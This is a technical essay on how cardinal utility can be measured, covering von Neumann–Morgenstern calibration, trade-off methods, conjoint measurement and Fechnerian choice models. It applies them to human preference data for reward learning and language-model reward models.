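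John Harsanyi, an economist, defended a richer reading of these utilities because he wanted to use them in ethics. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), he treated cardinal utility in both fields as resting on one principle. His later aggregation theorem assumes that each individual's preferences and society's satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society follows any unanimous preference. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, which looks like utilitarianism.

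The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up numbers without showing that they measure well-being. Suppose a person's well-being is the square of their expected utility, as in the last column of the table. Harsanyi's total is then a weighted sum of the square roots of people's well-being, which no utilitarian proposed to maximise. Weymark, who had helped to formalise this objection, returns to it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse were right to point out a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it settles the normative question in Harsanyi's favour.

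Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that the objection rests on an unwarranted assumption that "well-being" already names a quantity with a precise scale, whose relation to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility remains to be discovered. If the word never had such a scale, Harsanyi's choice of scale is not a mistake. This reply is stronger for well-being than for the two raters, because they report different feelings about the same response and a scale that gives both of them 0.7 omits that difference.

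### When people violate independence

The scale exists only for people who satisfy the axioms, and in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that break independence. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with prizes in millions:

| Gamble | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it gives them a million for certain. The same people often prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, where both options will probably pay nothing and gamble 4 offers the larger prize. Within each pair, the 89 tickets give the same result whichever gamble the person takes, so only the other 11 should matter, and those offer the same choice in both pairs. The preference for gamble 1 requires 11u(1) > 10u(5) + u(0), and the preference for gamble 4 requires the reverse inequality. No utility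 function can satisfy both, so a person with these preferences has no expected-utility scale.

Some theorists think people who choose this way have made a mistake they would correct on reflection. Allais thought the choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions, partly because they found no rival theory ready for practical use as a norm. They add that measuring someone's utilities is a descriptive task, so an analyst still has to allow for people who depart from the standard.

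One common departure is to treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Suppose a person treats a 0.7 chance of A as if it were a 0.6 chance. If they are indifferent between B and this gamble, then u(B) = 0.6, and an analyst who records 0.7 has the wrong scale.

People may not treat a 50-50 chance as even. Patrick Suppes and his collaborators wanted an event that people treat as equally likely to happen or not, so that they could compare utility gaps without assuming that people accept the stated odds. An event qualified if a person didn't care which of two prizes came with the event and which came with its failure. Baccelli and Mongin recount that subjects seemed to favour one side of a fair coin, and odd or even numbers on a fair die. The experimenters finally used a die with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. This appeared to solve the problem, but the data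 did not clearly show whether the subjects followed expected utility.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe devised a procedure that does not need the probability. In their money experiment, people imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The amounts below are in thousands of German marks or Dutch guilders.

| Investment | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
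|---|---|---|
| Common | 80 | 100 |
| New | 10 | Y |

Each subject stated the Y that would make the two investments equally good. Call this amount x₁, and let π be the weight that the subject gives to candidate 2's victory. Then

π·u(x₁) + (1 − π)·u(10) = π·u(100) + (1 − π)·u(80),

and therefore π·[u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − π)·[u(80) − u(10)].

The experimenters then replaced the 100 with x₁ and asked for a new Y, called x₂. The same algebra gives π·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − π)·[u(80) − u(10)]. The right-hand side is the same as before, so the left-hand sides are equal and π cancels. The step from x₁ to x₂ therefore adds as much utility as the step from 100 to x₁. Repeating the question produces a sequence of amounts that are equally spaced in utility.

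The 13 finance researchers in the experiment gave average values of about 215, 345, 503 and 709. Starting from 100, the steps are about 115, 130, 158 and 206. The steps grow, which shows diminishing marginal utility without any stated odds.

The method needs π to be positive and to stay the same from one question to the next, but π can differ from the true probability. The method therefore still works under rank-dependent utility, where an outcome's weight depends partly on whether it is the best or the worst in its gamble. The payoff under candidate 2 is always the larger one, so its rank never changes. The method also works under cumulative prospect theory, which combines such weights with separate treatment of gains and losses, because all the payoffs are gains. So it can still recover a utility scale for someone who makes the Allais choices because they overweight certainty, even though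 expected utility doesn't predict those choices.

Wakker and Deneffe compared the method with the calibration question used to build the scale above. For each subject, they set the utility of the starting point at 0 and x₄ at 1. The trade-off answers put x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 by construction. For each of these three amounts, the subjects then said what chance of getting x₄, and otherwise the starting point, would be as good as getting the amount for certain. A second experiment used years of life after an operation instead of money.

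| Outcome | Trade-off method | Calibration, money | Calibration, years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.358 | 0.535 |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.698 |
| x₃ | 0.75 | 0.793 | 0.875 |

If the subjects had satisfied expected utility, all three columns would match. For years of life, calibration makes the gap between the starting point and x₁ more than four times as large as the gap between x₃ and x₄, while the trade-off method makes them equal. Subjects also said which sure outcome was as good as an even gamble. Their answers differed significantly from the trade-off results for years of life but not for money.

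The trade-off results for money and life have similar curvature, although people were more cautious about gambles with their lives. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution comes from larger departures from expected utility. This supports Luce and Raiffa's warning, since a calibration answer of 0.7 can reflect how someone handles probabilities as well as how much they value B. Even after removing this distortion, we still need the extra premise to interpret the remaining gaps as strength of preference.

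One weakness of the experiments is that the outcomes were imaginary. Every subject also answered the trade-off questions first, because the later questions used those answers, so the order may have affected the comparison. An error in x₁ carries into every later step. In the life experiment, the researchers dropped 13 of the 54 subjects. They dropped nine for inconsistent, incomplete or missing answers, and four because no number of years would make them indifferent in the last question. The method also requires an outcome that the analyst can vary finely, such as money or time. Three fixed responses to a prompt can't be varied this way, so a developer would have to attach a payment or a waiting time to them.

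### Reward learning when outcomes depend on chance

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward for each move. A common way to learn the rewards from people is to show raters two short stretches of behaviour and assume they prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even error-free comparisons of this kind can fail to determine the best action when outcomes depend on chance.

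In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a win or a reward of −10, each with probability one half. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if the win is worth 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. But raters who compare completed episodes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so a learner cannot infer from their comparisons which action is better.

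If raters compared the two actions before seeing any result, they would be comparing a gamble with a sure outcome, and their answers would distinguish the two cases. Knox and colleagues propose a model in which raters do something similar even after seeing the result. The model assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones in expected reward. When the win is worth 11, such a rater prefers the risky action to the safe one even if the gamble lost. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. To judge the decision, a rater needs some idea of the odds and of what a good policy would do.

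They prove that preferences based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. This is weaker than identifying a cardinal scale. In the example, error-free regret comparisons show that the win is worth more than 10, but the comparisons come out the same whether the win is worth 11 or 1,000. To find the win's value relative to the loss, one would have to vary the odds until the rater is indifferent, as in the calibration procedure.

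Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show what a complete set of such comparisons would determine. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Suppose a rater can compare any two probability distributions over the trajectories that are possible from the starting states, and always prefers the one with the higher expected return. Their Theorem 3.12 says that these preferences determine the reward function up to three kinds of change:

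- multiplying all rewards by one positive number;
- changing the rewards of moves that the agent can never reach;
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that has the same value k at every starting state and is zero at states where the task has ended.

The last of these, *potential shaping*, lowers every return by the same constant, k. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second move, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The cancelling continues along the trajectory, and discounting shrinks the remaining later term to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) = −k.

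This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with returns as utilities. The preferences fix returns up to a positive affine transformation, whose factor comes from multiplying the rewards and whose constant comes from shaping. Skalse and colleagues complete the proof by showing that two reward functions with identical returns on all these trajectories can differ only by shaping with k = 0 and by the rewards of unreachable moves.

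None of the three changes affects which policies are optimal in the environment where the rater made the comparisons, so comparisons of distributions give enough information to choose a policy there. If outcomes depend on chance, comparisons of single trajectories do not give enough information, even when they are error-free. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can also carry cardinal information, but only under particular assumptions about the noise. Their guarantee for distributions requires unlimited data and a rater who satisfies the axioms exactly, and it does not cover rewards for moves that become reachable only in a new environment.

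A language model also produces a lottery, since it can give different responses to the same prompt. Raters normally see one sampled response from each model, so they compare outcomes rather than lotteries. A calibration question would have them compare a model that always writes B with one that writes A 70% of the time and C otherwise. The answers would fix the ratios of the utility gaps between responses to that prompt, but would not give different prompts a common unit. A common unit would require gambles over responses to several prompts at once, which means comparing whole models, and Whitfill and Slocum considered that impractical.

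## Can trade-offs between attributes fix a scale without gambles or noise?

Suppose a rater compares summaries of a report, and the summaries differ in accuracy and length. The rater makes no errors and nothing depends on chance, so the data are again only a ranking. But the rater must sometimes choose between a more accurate summary and a shorter one. Under certain conditions, these trade-offs fix a cardinal scale for each attribute.

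Measurement theorists call this *additive conjoint measurement*. Gérard Debreu proved a version of the result in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved a more general, algebraic version in 1964, and Luce, David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky covered it in full in a 1971 textbook. In each version, an accuracy level a has a number f(a), a length p has a number g(p), and the rater prefers (a, p) to (b, q) exactly when f(a) + g(p) > f(b) + g(q).

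### Four conditions on the ranking

In the tables below, each condition holds on the left and fails on the right. The entries are positions in the rater's ranking, where higher numbers are better and equal numbers are ties.

*Independence* requires that the order of the levels of one attribute not depend on the level of the other.

| Accuracy | Long (holds) | Short (holds) | Long (fails) | Short (fails) |
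|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

On the right, the rater wants an inaccurate summary to be short and an accurate one to be long. No single pair of numbers for "long" and "short" can represent both preferences.

*Double cancellation* involves three levels of each attribute. Suppose the rater prefers a long summary with middle accuracy to a medium-length one with low accuracy, and a medium-length summary with high accuracy to a short one with middle accuracy. If utilities add, we can write these preferences as two inequalities and sum them. The terms for middle accuracy and medium length cancel, so the rater must prefer the long summary with high accuracy to the short one with low accuracy.

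| Accuracy | Long (holds) | Medium (holds) | Short (holds) | Long (fails) | Medium (fails) | Short (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the last pair. Both satisfy independence, because the numbers rise along every row and down every column, but no additive scores fit the ranking on the right. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) uses the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation with ties in place of preferences, which is enough when the other conditions hold.

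*Solvability* requires that the rater can find exact matches. If one long summary is better than a given target and another is worse, some level of accuracy must make a long summary exactly as good as the target.

| Accuracy | Long (holds) | Medium (holds) | Short (holds) | Long (fails) | Medium (fails) | Short (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
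| High | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

On the right, the summary in position 2 falls between the long summaries in positions 1 and 3, and no long summary matches it. Luce and Tukey's original theory assumed that a match always exists, even for targets outside the available range. Narens and Luce explain that this assumption is too strong because human hearing has limits, so a listener can't always make one tone as loud as another by changing only its frequency. The 1971 treatment assumes a match only when some available options are better than the target and others are worse.

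The *Archimedean condition* rules out differences that are infinitely large compared with others. In the next table, accuracy means getting minor points right and, in the last row, getting the main fact right.

| Accuracy | Long (holds) | Short (holds) | Long (fails) | Short (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One minor point | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| n minor points | n + 1 | n + 2 | n + 1 | n + 2 |
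| The main fact | 10 | 11 | above all n | above all n |

Each minor point compensates for the same increase in length, so the minor points are all worth the same amount. Nine of them are worth as much as the main fact on the left, but no number of them is enough on the right, so the main fact's value under f would have to be larger than every real number.

If the ranking is complete and transitive and both attributes matter, these four conditions guarantee that f and g exist. An additive ranking must satisfy all of them except solvability. For example, the ranking on the right of the solvability table fails solvability but is additive, with f = 0, 4, 11 and g = 0, 2, 8. Debreu's version replaces solvability and the Archimedean condition with continuity and connectedness. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalises Debreu's theorem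 but argues that the algebraic conditions are preferable. With three or more attributes that matter, Debreu's theorem does not require double cancellation, provided that independence holds for every subset of the attributes.

### Building a standard sequence

To measure accuracy, we choose a fixed change in length and repeatedly ask the rater how much accuracy would make up for it. Suppose accuracy is the percentage of claims that are correct, and the change is an increase from 200 words to 400, which the rater dislikes.

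1. We start with a 200-word summary that is 60% accurate and ask how accurate a 400-word summary would have to be to be just as good. The rater says 68%.
2. We repeat the question for a 200-word summary that is 68% accurate. The rater says 78%.
3. We repeat it again, starting from 78%. The rater says 90%.

The first answer means that f(68) + g(400) = f(60) + g(200), so f(68) − f(60) = g(200) − g(400). The right-hand side is the same for the other two answers, so the steps from 60 to 68, from 68 to 78 and from 78 to 90 are equal in utility. If we set f(60) = 0 and f(68) = 1, then f(78) = 2 and f(90) = 3. Levels that are equally spaced in utility, like these, are called a *standard sequence*.

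A smaller change in length divides the scale more finely. Suppose raising accuracy to 64% makes up for a change from 300 words to 400, and raising it again to 68% makes up for a second such change. Then f(64) = 0.5. Solvability ensures the levels we need exist, and the Archimedean condition ensures the sequence passes any given level after finitely many steps, unless it runs out of levels first. Smaller steps let us measure every level as precisely as we like.

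The zero of each scale can be chosen separately. Adding 10 to every accuracy score and subtracting 5 from every length score raises every total by 5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the two scales must share a unit. With g(400) = 0 and g(200) = 1, both sides of the first match total 1. Doubling only the accuracy scores would make the totals 2 and 1, so the two sides would no longer match. The permitted changes are therefore f′ = αf + β and g′ = αg + γ, with the same positive α in both.

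The trade-off method from Wakker and Deneffe's investment experiment also produces a standard sequence. The two attributes are the payoffs under the two election results, and the fixed change is from 10 to 80 in the payoff if candidate 1 wins.

### Why a ranking is enough here

When options have no internal structure, each score only has to keep its place in the order. Here, f(68) contributes to the total of every summary that is 68% accurate, whatever its length, so any new value for f(68) must preserve all the comparisons involving those summaries. Preferring (b, p) to (a, q) means that f(b) − f(a) > g(q) − g(p), so a choice that trades one attribute for the other shows which of two utility gaps is larger.

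The discovery settled a dispute about what science can measure. We measure length by putting rods end to end. In 1940, a majority of the British committee that had prompted Stevens's work declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because sensations have no such operation. Narens and Luce describe a construction by Eric Holman that finds an equivalent operation inside a conjoint ranking. To add the accuracy steps from 60 to 68 and from 60 to 78, we find a change in length that the step from 60 to 78 offsets, then ask what accuracy offsets the same change if we start at 68. If utilities add, the answer is 90, which is 2 + 1 = 3 units above 60. An answer of 85 would contradict the additive form, so data can refute the assumption that utilities add.

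Debreu's proof uses a geometric result by the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen about when three families of curves are equivalent to families of parallel straight lines. On a graph of accuracy against length, the three families are the lines of equal accuracy, the lines of equal length and the indifference curves, which join summaries the rater finds equally good. When the equivalence holds, we can stretch the two axes until the indifference curves become straight and parallel, and the stretched axes are the utility scales. Debreu applied the same result to gambles and to random choice.

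### Adding or multiplying

We can also represent any additive ranking by multiplication. If F = 2^f and G = 2^g, then F × G = 2^(f+g), which ranks the summaries as f + g does.

| Accuracy | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1 |
| 68% | 1 | 2 |
| 78% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 3 | 8 |

In the additive column the three gaps are equal, while in the multiplicative column each gap is twice the one before. The rater's trade-offs fit both columns, so these scales are cardinal only relative to a chosen format. The same is true of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Within the multiplicative format, we can multiply each set of scores by a positive constant and raise both sets to the same positive power without changing the trade-offs they represent. Stevens called this kind of scale a log-interval scale.

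Narens and Luce point out that physicists face the same choice and usually settle it by convention. The mass of an object is its density times its volume, but density squared times volume squared would rank objects in the same order. Physicists fix the exponent at 1 so that the volume in this formula matches the volume they get by adding volumes together.

The conjoint ranking also does not show how the rater would choose between gambles. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the same summaries ranks them in the same order as f + g, but it can be any increasing function of f + g. Steps in accuracy that are equal on the rater's conjoint scale may therefore be unequal on a scale built from gambles. Treating either scale as a measure of strength of preference requires a further assumption.

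### What finite data leave open

The uniqueness result requires many attribute levels. With only a few, the ranking limits the ratios of gaps but does not fix them. The nine-summary ranking that satisfied double cancellation contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and both sets of scores below fit all of them.

| Scores | Low, middle, high accuracy | Long, medium, short |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0, 4, 11 | 0, 2, 8 |
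| Second set | 0, 10, 1,000 | 0, 5, 992 |

The gap from middle to high accuracy is 1.75 times the gap from low to middle in the first set and 99 times in the second. Any ratio above 1 is possible. The ratio can't be 1 or less, because two of the comparisons show that cutting a summary from medium to short is worth more than raising accuracy from low to middle and less than raising it from middle to high.

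These data order the three accuracy levels and also the gaps between them. Psychologists call the result an ordered metric scale. Adams and Fagot, in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, found that an additive utility model leads to such a scale under some conditions and to an interval scale only under more restrictive ones.

Exact ties can narrow the remaining range to a single value. If the rater finds that the same change in length exactly offsets the step from low to middle accuracy and the step from middle to high, the two steps are equal and middle accuracy lies halfway between low and high. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite sets of levels determine the scores up to the choice of a zero for each attribute and a shared unit.

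### When attributes interact

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Some interactions come only from the choice of numbers. If an analyst scores summaries by multiplying accuracy by brevity, a cut in length adds more points to an accurate summary than to an inaccurate one. Taking logarithms of the scores removes this interaction without changing the ranking. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) describes the central question as whether some increasing transformation of the results can remove the interaction.

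No transformation can remove an interaction that violates independence or double cancellation, because those conditions depend only on the ranking. For example, a rater who wants accurate summaries long and inaccurate ones short violates independence. If independence holds but double cancellation fails, accuracy and length still have their own orders, and Narens and Luce show that many such structures have numerical representations that combine the scores by some other rule. A rich class of these structures has the same types of scale as physics. The analyst then has to find the rule, and can't assume that steps in accuracy add up because they offset the same change in length.

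### Have psychologists shown that their attributes qualify?

Joel Michell argues that his fellow psychologists treat abilities and attitudes as quantities without first testing whether they have the structure of quantities. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* explains that, on this view, standard methods of analysing tests may be inadequate, and additive conjoint measurement offers a stronger foundation. The chapter also reports the psychologist Klaas Sijtsma's observation that taking the view seriously would require major changes in psychology.

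One reply appeals to the *Rasch model*, which makes the probability that a person answers a test item correctly a logistic function of the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. People and items take the place of accuracy and length. If the model is true, its probabilities satisfy every cancellation condition, so some psychologists regard a good fit as evidence of measurement. Perline, Wright and Wainer checked the conditions and found considerable violations in data from a parole questionnaire but not in data from intelligence tests of Danish soldiers.

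In 2011, Andrew Kyngdon, who disputes that reply, checked the conditions on a reading test. They held only when he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the items' published difficulties. Michell has added an objection he calls the Rasch paradox. Without randomness in the model, a person passes every item below their ability and fails every item above it, which leaves only an order. The model's interval scale therefore depends on the form of the error, whereas a conjoint ranking gives an interval scale without any error.

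Successful tests are often weak evidence, because random rankings of small tables often pass too. Of the 42 rankings without ties that satisfy independence on a three-by-three table, 36 also satisfy double cancellation, so a ranking picked at random from the 42 passes 86% of the time. Three studies of attitudes towards sets of six statements found that the conditions held, but Michell calculated that random orders would pass about 59% of the time. The conditions failed when Kyngdon and Ben Richards used eight statements.

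Failures are also hard to interpret, because the conditions allow for no mistakes and real judgments contain many. For loudness heard with two ears, Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube rejected double cancellation in 1983, but in 2005 Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce found that listeners satisfied the Thomsen condition. Luce (1996) acknowledged that making measurement theory more useful might require something quite distinct from classical methods. Michell's critics can fairly object that noisy data rarely settle the test he asks for, but this objection doesn't show that the attributes are quantities.

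### Money as a second attribute

Economists often measure an improvement by what a person would pay for it, which makes money a second attribute. The options become pairs (x, m), where x might be a response to a prompt and m is the money the person has left. Baccelli and Mongin identify two premises behind such measures:

- Separability: the person ranks amounts of money in the same way whatever x is. They call this a substantial assumption.
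- Continuity: for any pair (x, m) and any other option y, some amount m′ makes (y, m′) exactly as good as (x, m).

Separability means that a person's preferences between amounts of money are independent of the other attributes, and it can fail. Someone who helps a friend move house may prefer no payment to a small one, but would want the small payment for doing the same work for a stranger.

Even when both premises hold, payments need not be proportional to utility gaps. Suppose that utility is u(x) + √m, where m is money, and that the person has 100 euros. They would pay up to 19 euros for an improvement worth 1 unit, since √81 = 9, and up to 36 euros for one worth 2 units, since √64 = 8. The payments put the two improvements in the right order, but their ratio is about 1.9 instead of 2. With 400 euros, the same person would pay up to 39 euros for the smaller improvement. Ratios of payments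 equal ratios of gaps only if each euro adds the same utility, in which case the amount a person would pay for an improvement doesn't depend on how much money they have.

A standard sequence can correct for this. We ask how much the person would pay for the smaller improvement when they have 100 euros, then 81, and then 64. They would be left with 81, 64 and 49 euros, so 100, 81, 64 and 49 are equally spaced in utility. The person would pay 36 euros for the larger improvement when they have 100, which takes them two steps down to 64. If utilities add, they must pay exactly 32 euros for it when they have 81, which takes them two steps down to 49.

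A second adjustable attribute helps with options that nobody can vary finely, such as three fixed responses. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that with three or more attributes, solvability on two of them is enough. In its medical example, money and length of life are adjustable and states of health are fixed. A developer could likewise vary a payment and a waiting time and use the trade-offs to measure the gaps between the three responses, if the rater's preferences are additive over all three attributes.

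## Do choice frequencies measure differences in utility?

Real raters make mistakes and change their minds, and the pattern of their inconsistency may carry information that a perfectly consistent rater's choices lack. If a rater picks A over B 55% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, we might conclude that A is only slightly better than B, while B is much better than C.

The idea began with Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. He measured sensations by how well people can tell stimuli apart. Suppose people judge 102 grams to be heavier than 100 grams in 75% of trials, and do equally well with 204 grams against 200. By this measure, the two steps feel equally large, although one is 2 grams and the other is 4.

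Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied a method from psychophysics to choice. They quote the field's old adage that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people always or never notice them. For utility, "chosen over" replaces "judged heavier than". Utility has no physical unit like the gram, so the scale has to come from the choice frequencies alone.

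The resulting *Fechner model* is P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)), where F is an increasing link function with F(t) + F(−t) = 1. Two options with the same utility are each chosen half the time. The model makes the strong assumption that any two pairs with the same utility gap have the same choice probability, whether the options are good or bad and whether or not they resemble each other. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, points out that if F is flat around zero, some nonzero utility gaps leave the choice at 50-50 and nobody can detect them. The derivations below therefore assume that F is strictly increasing.

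### From frequencies to gaps

If we know the link function F, we can find each utility gap by applying the inverse of F to the choice frequency. For the logistic link, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the frequency with which the rater picks the better option. If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the gaps are about 0.85 and 1.39.

| Pair | Frequency | Utility gap |
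|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| A over C | 0.903 (predicted) | 2.23 (sum of the other two) |

The utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the first two choice frequencies predict the third. If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the logistic link predicts that they will pick A over C about 90.3% of the time. If they pick A over C only 80% of the time, no utilities fit all three frequencies under that link. The estimated gaps also depend on using the right link function F, which converts utility gaps into choice probabilities. A link based on the normal distribution gives gaps of 0.524 and 0.842 for the first two pairs and predicts 91.4% for the third.

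### One free constant for each linked group

Suppose two sets of scores, u and v, both fit the data under the same link F. Then F(v(x) − v(y)) = F(u(x) − u(y)) for every pair x and y that raters have compared. Since F rises everywhere, v(x) − v(y) = u(x) − u(y), so v(x) − u(x) = v(y) − u(y). The two scores of x differ by the same amount as the two scores of y. If raters have also compared y with z, the two scores of z differ by that amount too, and the same holds along any chain of comparisons.

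Options that such a chain connects form a linked group. Within a group, v equals u plus a constant. The constant can differ between groups because no comparison joins them. Adding a constant to every score in a group leaves all the gaps in the data unchanged. With n options in k groups, the frequencies fix n − k independent gaps. Linking the options within their groups takes n − k pairs, and each additional pair is a test of the model, as A against C was above.

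Batley's *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (2007) uses the term *translational invariance* for the case where the same constant is added to every option's utility. The unit is fixed here because specifying F includes setting its noise level.

Raters who provide training data for a reward model compare only responses to the same prompt. A sufficiently flexible reward model could therefore add a different constant to its scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. If a response to one prompt scores 5 and a response to another scores 3, that is no evidence that the first response is better.

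If the same F and noise level apply to every prompt, a utility gap of 1 has the same size on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum found that error-free comparisons lack this common unit. A developer could therefore use noisy choices to work out how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another, provided that the Fechner model is true and its gaps are the ones the developer cares about.

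### Debreu's theorem

If the set of options is rich enough, we don't need to know F in advance. Debreu proved this in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. As Davidson and Marschak restate the theorem, it has three conditions:

1. Solvability: if a probability q lies between P(b over a) and P(c over a), there is an option d with P(d over a) = q.
2. The *quadruple condition*: if P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d).
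3. Continuity: P(x over z) depends continuously on P(x over y) and P(y over z).

If, in addition to the earlier assumptions, P(a over b) and P(b over a) sum to 1 and neither is 0 or 1, then there is a utility function u for which P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The quadruple condition restates an algebraic fact in terms of frequencies. If u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Any data that fit the model must therefore satisfy the condition.

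Choices can look orderly and still violate it. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) gives an example in which options have values between 0 and 1, and an option with value x beats one with a lower value y with probability ½ + ½x²(x − y). Four such options, W, X, Y and Z, could have values 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0.

| Pair | Frequency |
|---|---|
| W over X | 56.25% |
| Y over Z | 56.25% |
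| W over Y | 75% |
| X over Z | 83.5% |

The better option always wins more than half the time. But if frequencies depended only on gaps, the first two rows would make the gap from W to X equal to the gap from Y to Z. Adding the gap from X to Y to each would make the gap from W to Y equal to the gap from X to Z, but those two pairs have different frequencies. In this example the person discriminates more sharply between good options than between bad ones, so assigning the options different values cannot make the frequencies measure gaps.

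### Building the scale from midpoints

When the conditions hold, we can construct the scale without calculating anything from F. We start with two options, x and y, and set u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0. Then we look for an option z such that P(x over z) = P(z over y). Equal probabilities mean equal utility gaps, so u(z) = 1/2. Davidson and Marschak call z a *stochastic midpoint*.

A midpoint between z and y gets utility 1/4, and one between x and z gets 3/4. We can place any option between x and y as precisely as we like by repeating the halving. To extend the scale beyond x, we look for an option w such that x is the midpoint of w and y, which gives u(w) = 2. Once the scale is complete, we can find F by plotting the choice frequencies against the utility differences.

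This procedure fails when midpoints don't exist. Among the three responses above, B is not halfway between A and C, because A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the logistic link, a midpoint would lose to A about 75% of the time and beat C equally often, but there may be no such response available. Without a known F, the three frequencies show only that the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) can be any number between 1/2 and 1, because for each such value some increasing F gives the right frequencies.

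For three options, Davidson and Marschak find that a utility function exists whenever the choices satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if people choose x over y, and y over z, at least half the time, they choose x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices, and strictly more often if neither pair is an even split. For larger finite sets, neither this condition nor the quadruple condition is enough. An analyst has to write down an inequality for every comparison between two frequencies and check whether any set of utilities satisfies them all.

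### Ratios instead of differences

Even with a rich set of options and a known link F, the same model can be written using differences on one scale or ratios on another. Let v(x) = exp(u(x)) and G(r) = F(ln r). Then u(x) − u(y) = ln(v(x)/v(y)), so the Fechner model P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)) becomes P(x over y) = G(v(x)/v(y)). This holds for every link, and the two versions predict the same frequency for every pair.

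| Response | u | v = exp(u) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.23 | 9.33 |
| B | 1.39 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B in the u column, but smaller in the v column, where the gaps are 3 and 5.33. A stochastic midpoint's score in u is the average of its neighbours' scores, while in v it is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. As with error-free reports of preference differences, the scale is cardinal only relative to a format.

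### Noisy choices between gambles

Midpoints are easier to construct with gambles than with texts, because an experimenter can vary the probabilities as finely as necessary. An even chance of x or y has an expected utility halfway between u(x) and u(y). If people maximise expected utility with Fechner noise, they should therefore choose x over the gamble as often as they choose the gamble over y.

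In 2008, Pavlo Blavatskyy and John Dagsvik separately published axioms for this model. Blavatskyy's version, as Ryan presents it, needs four:

- The probabilities of choosing a over b and b over a sum to 1.
- Choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.
- A continuity condition holds for mixtures of gambles.
- Replacing a shared component of two gambles does not change how often people choose one over the other.

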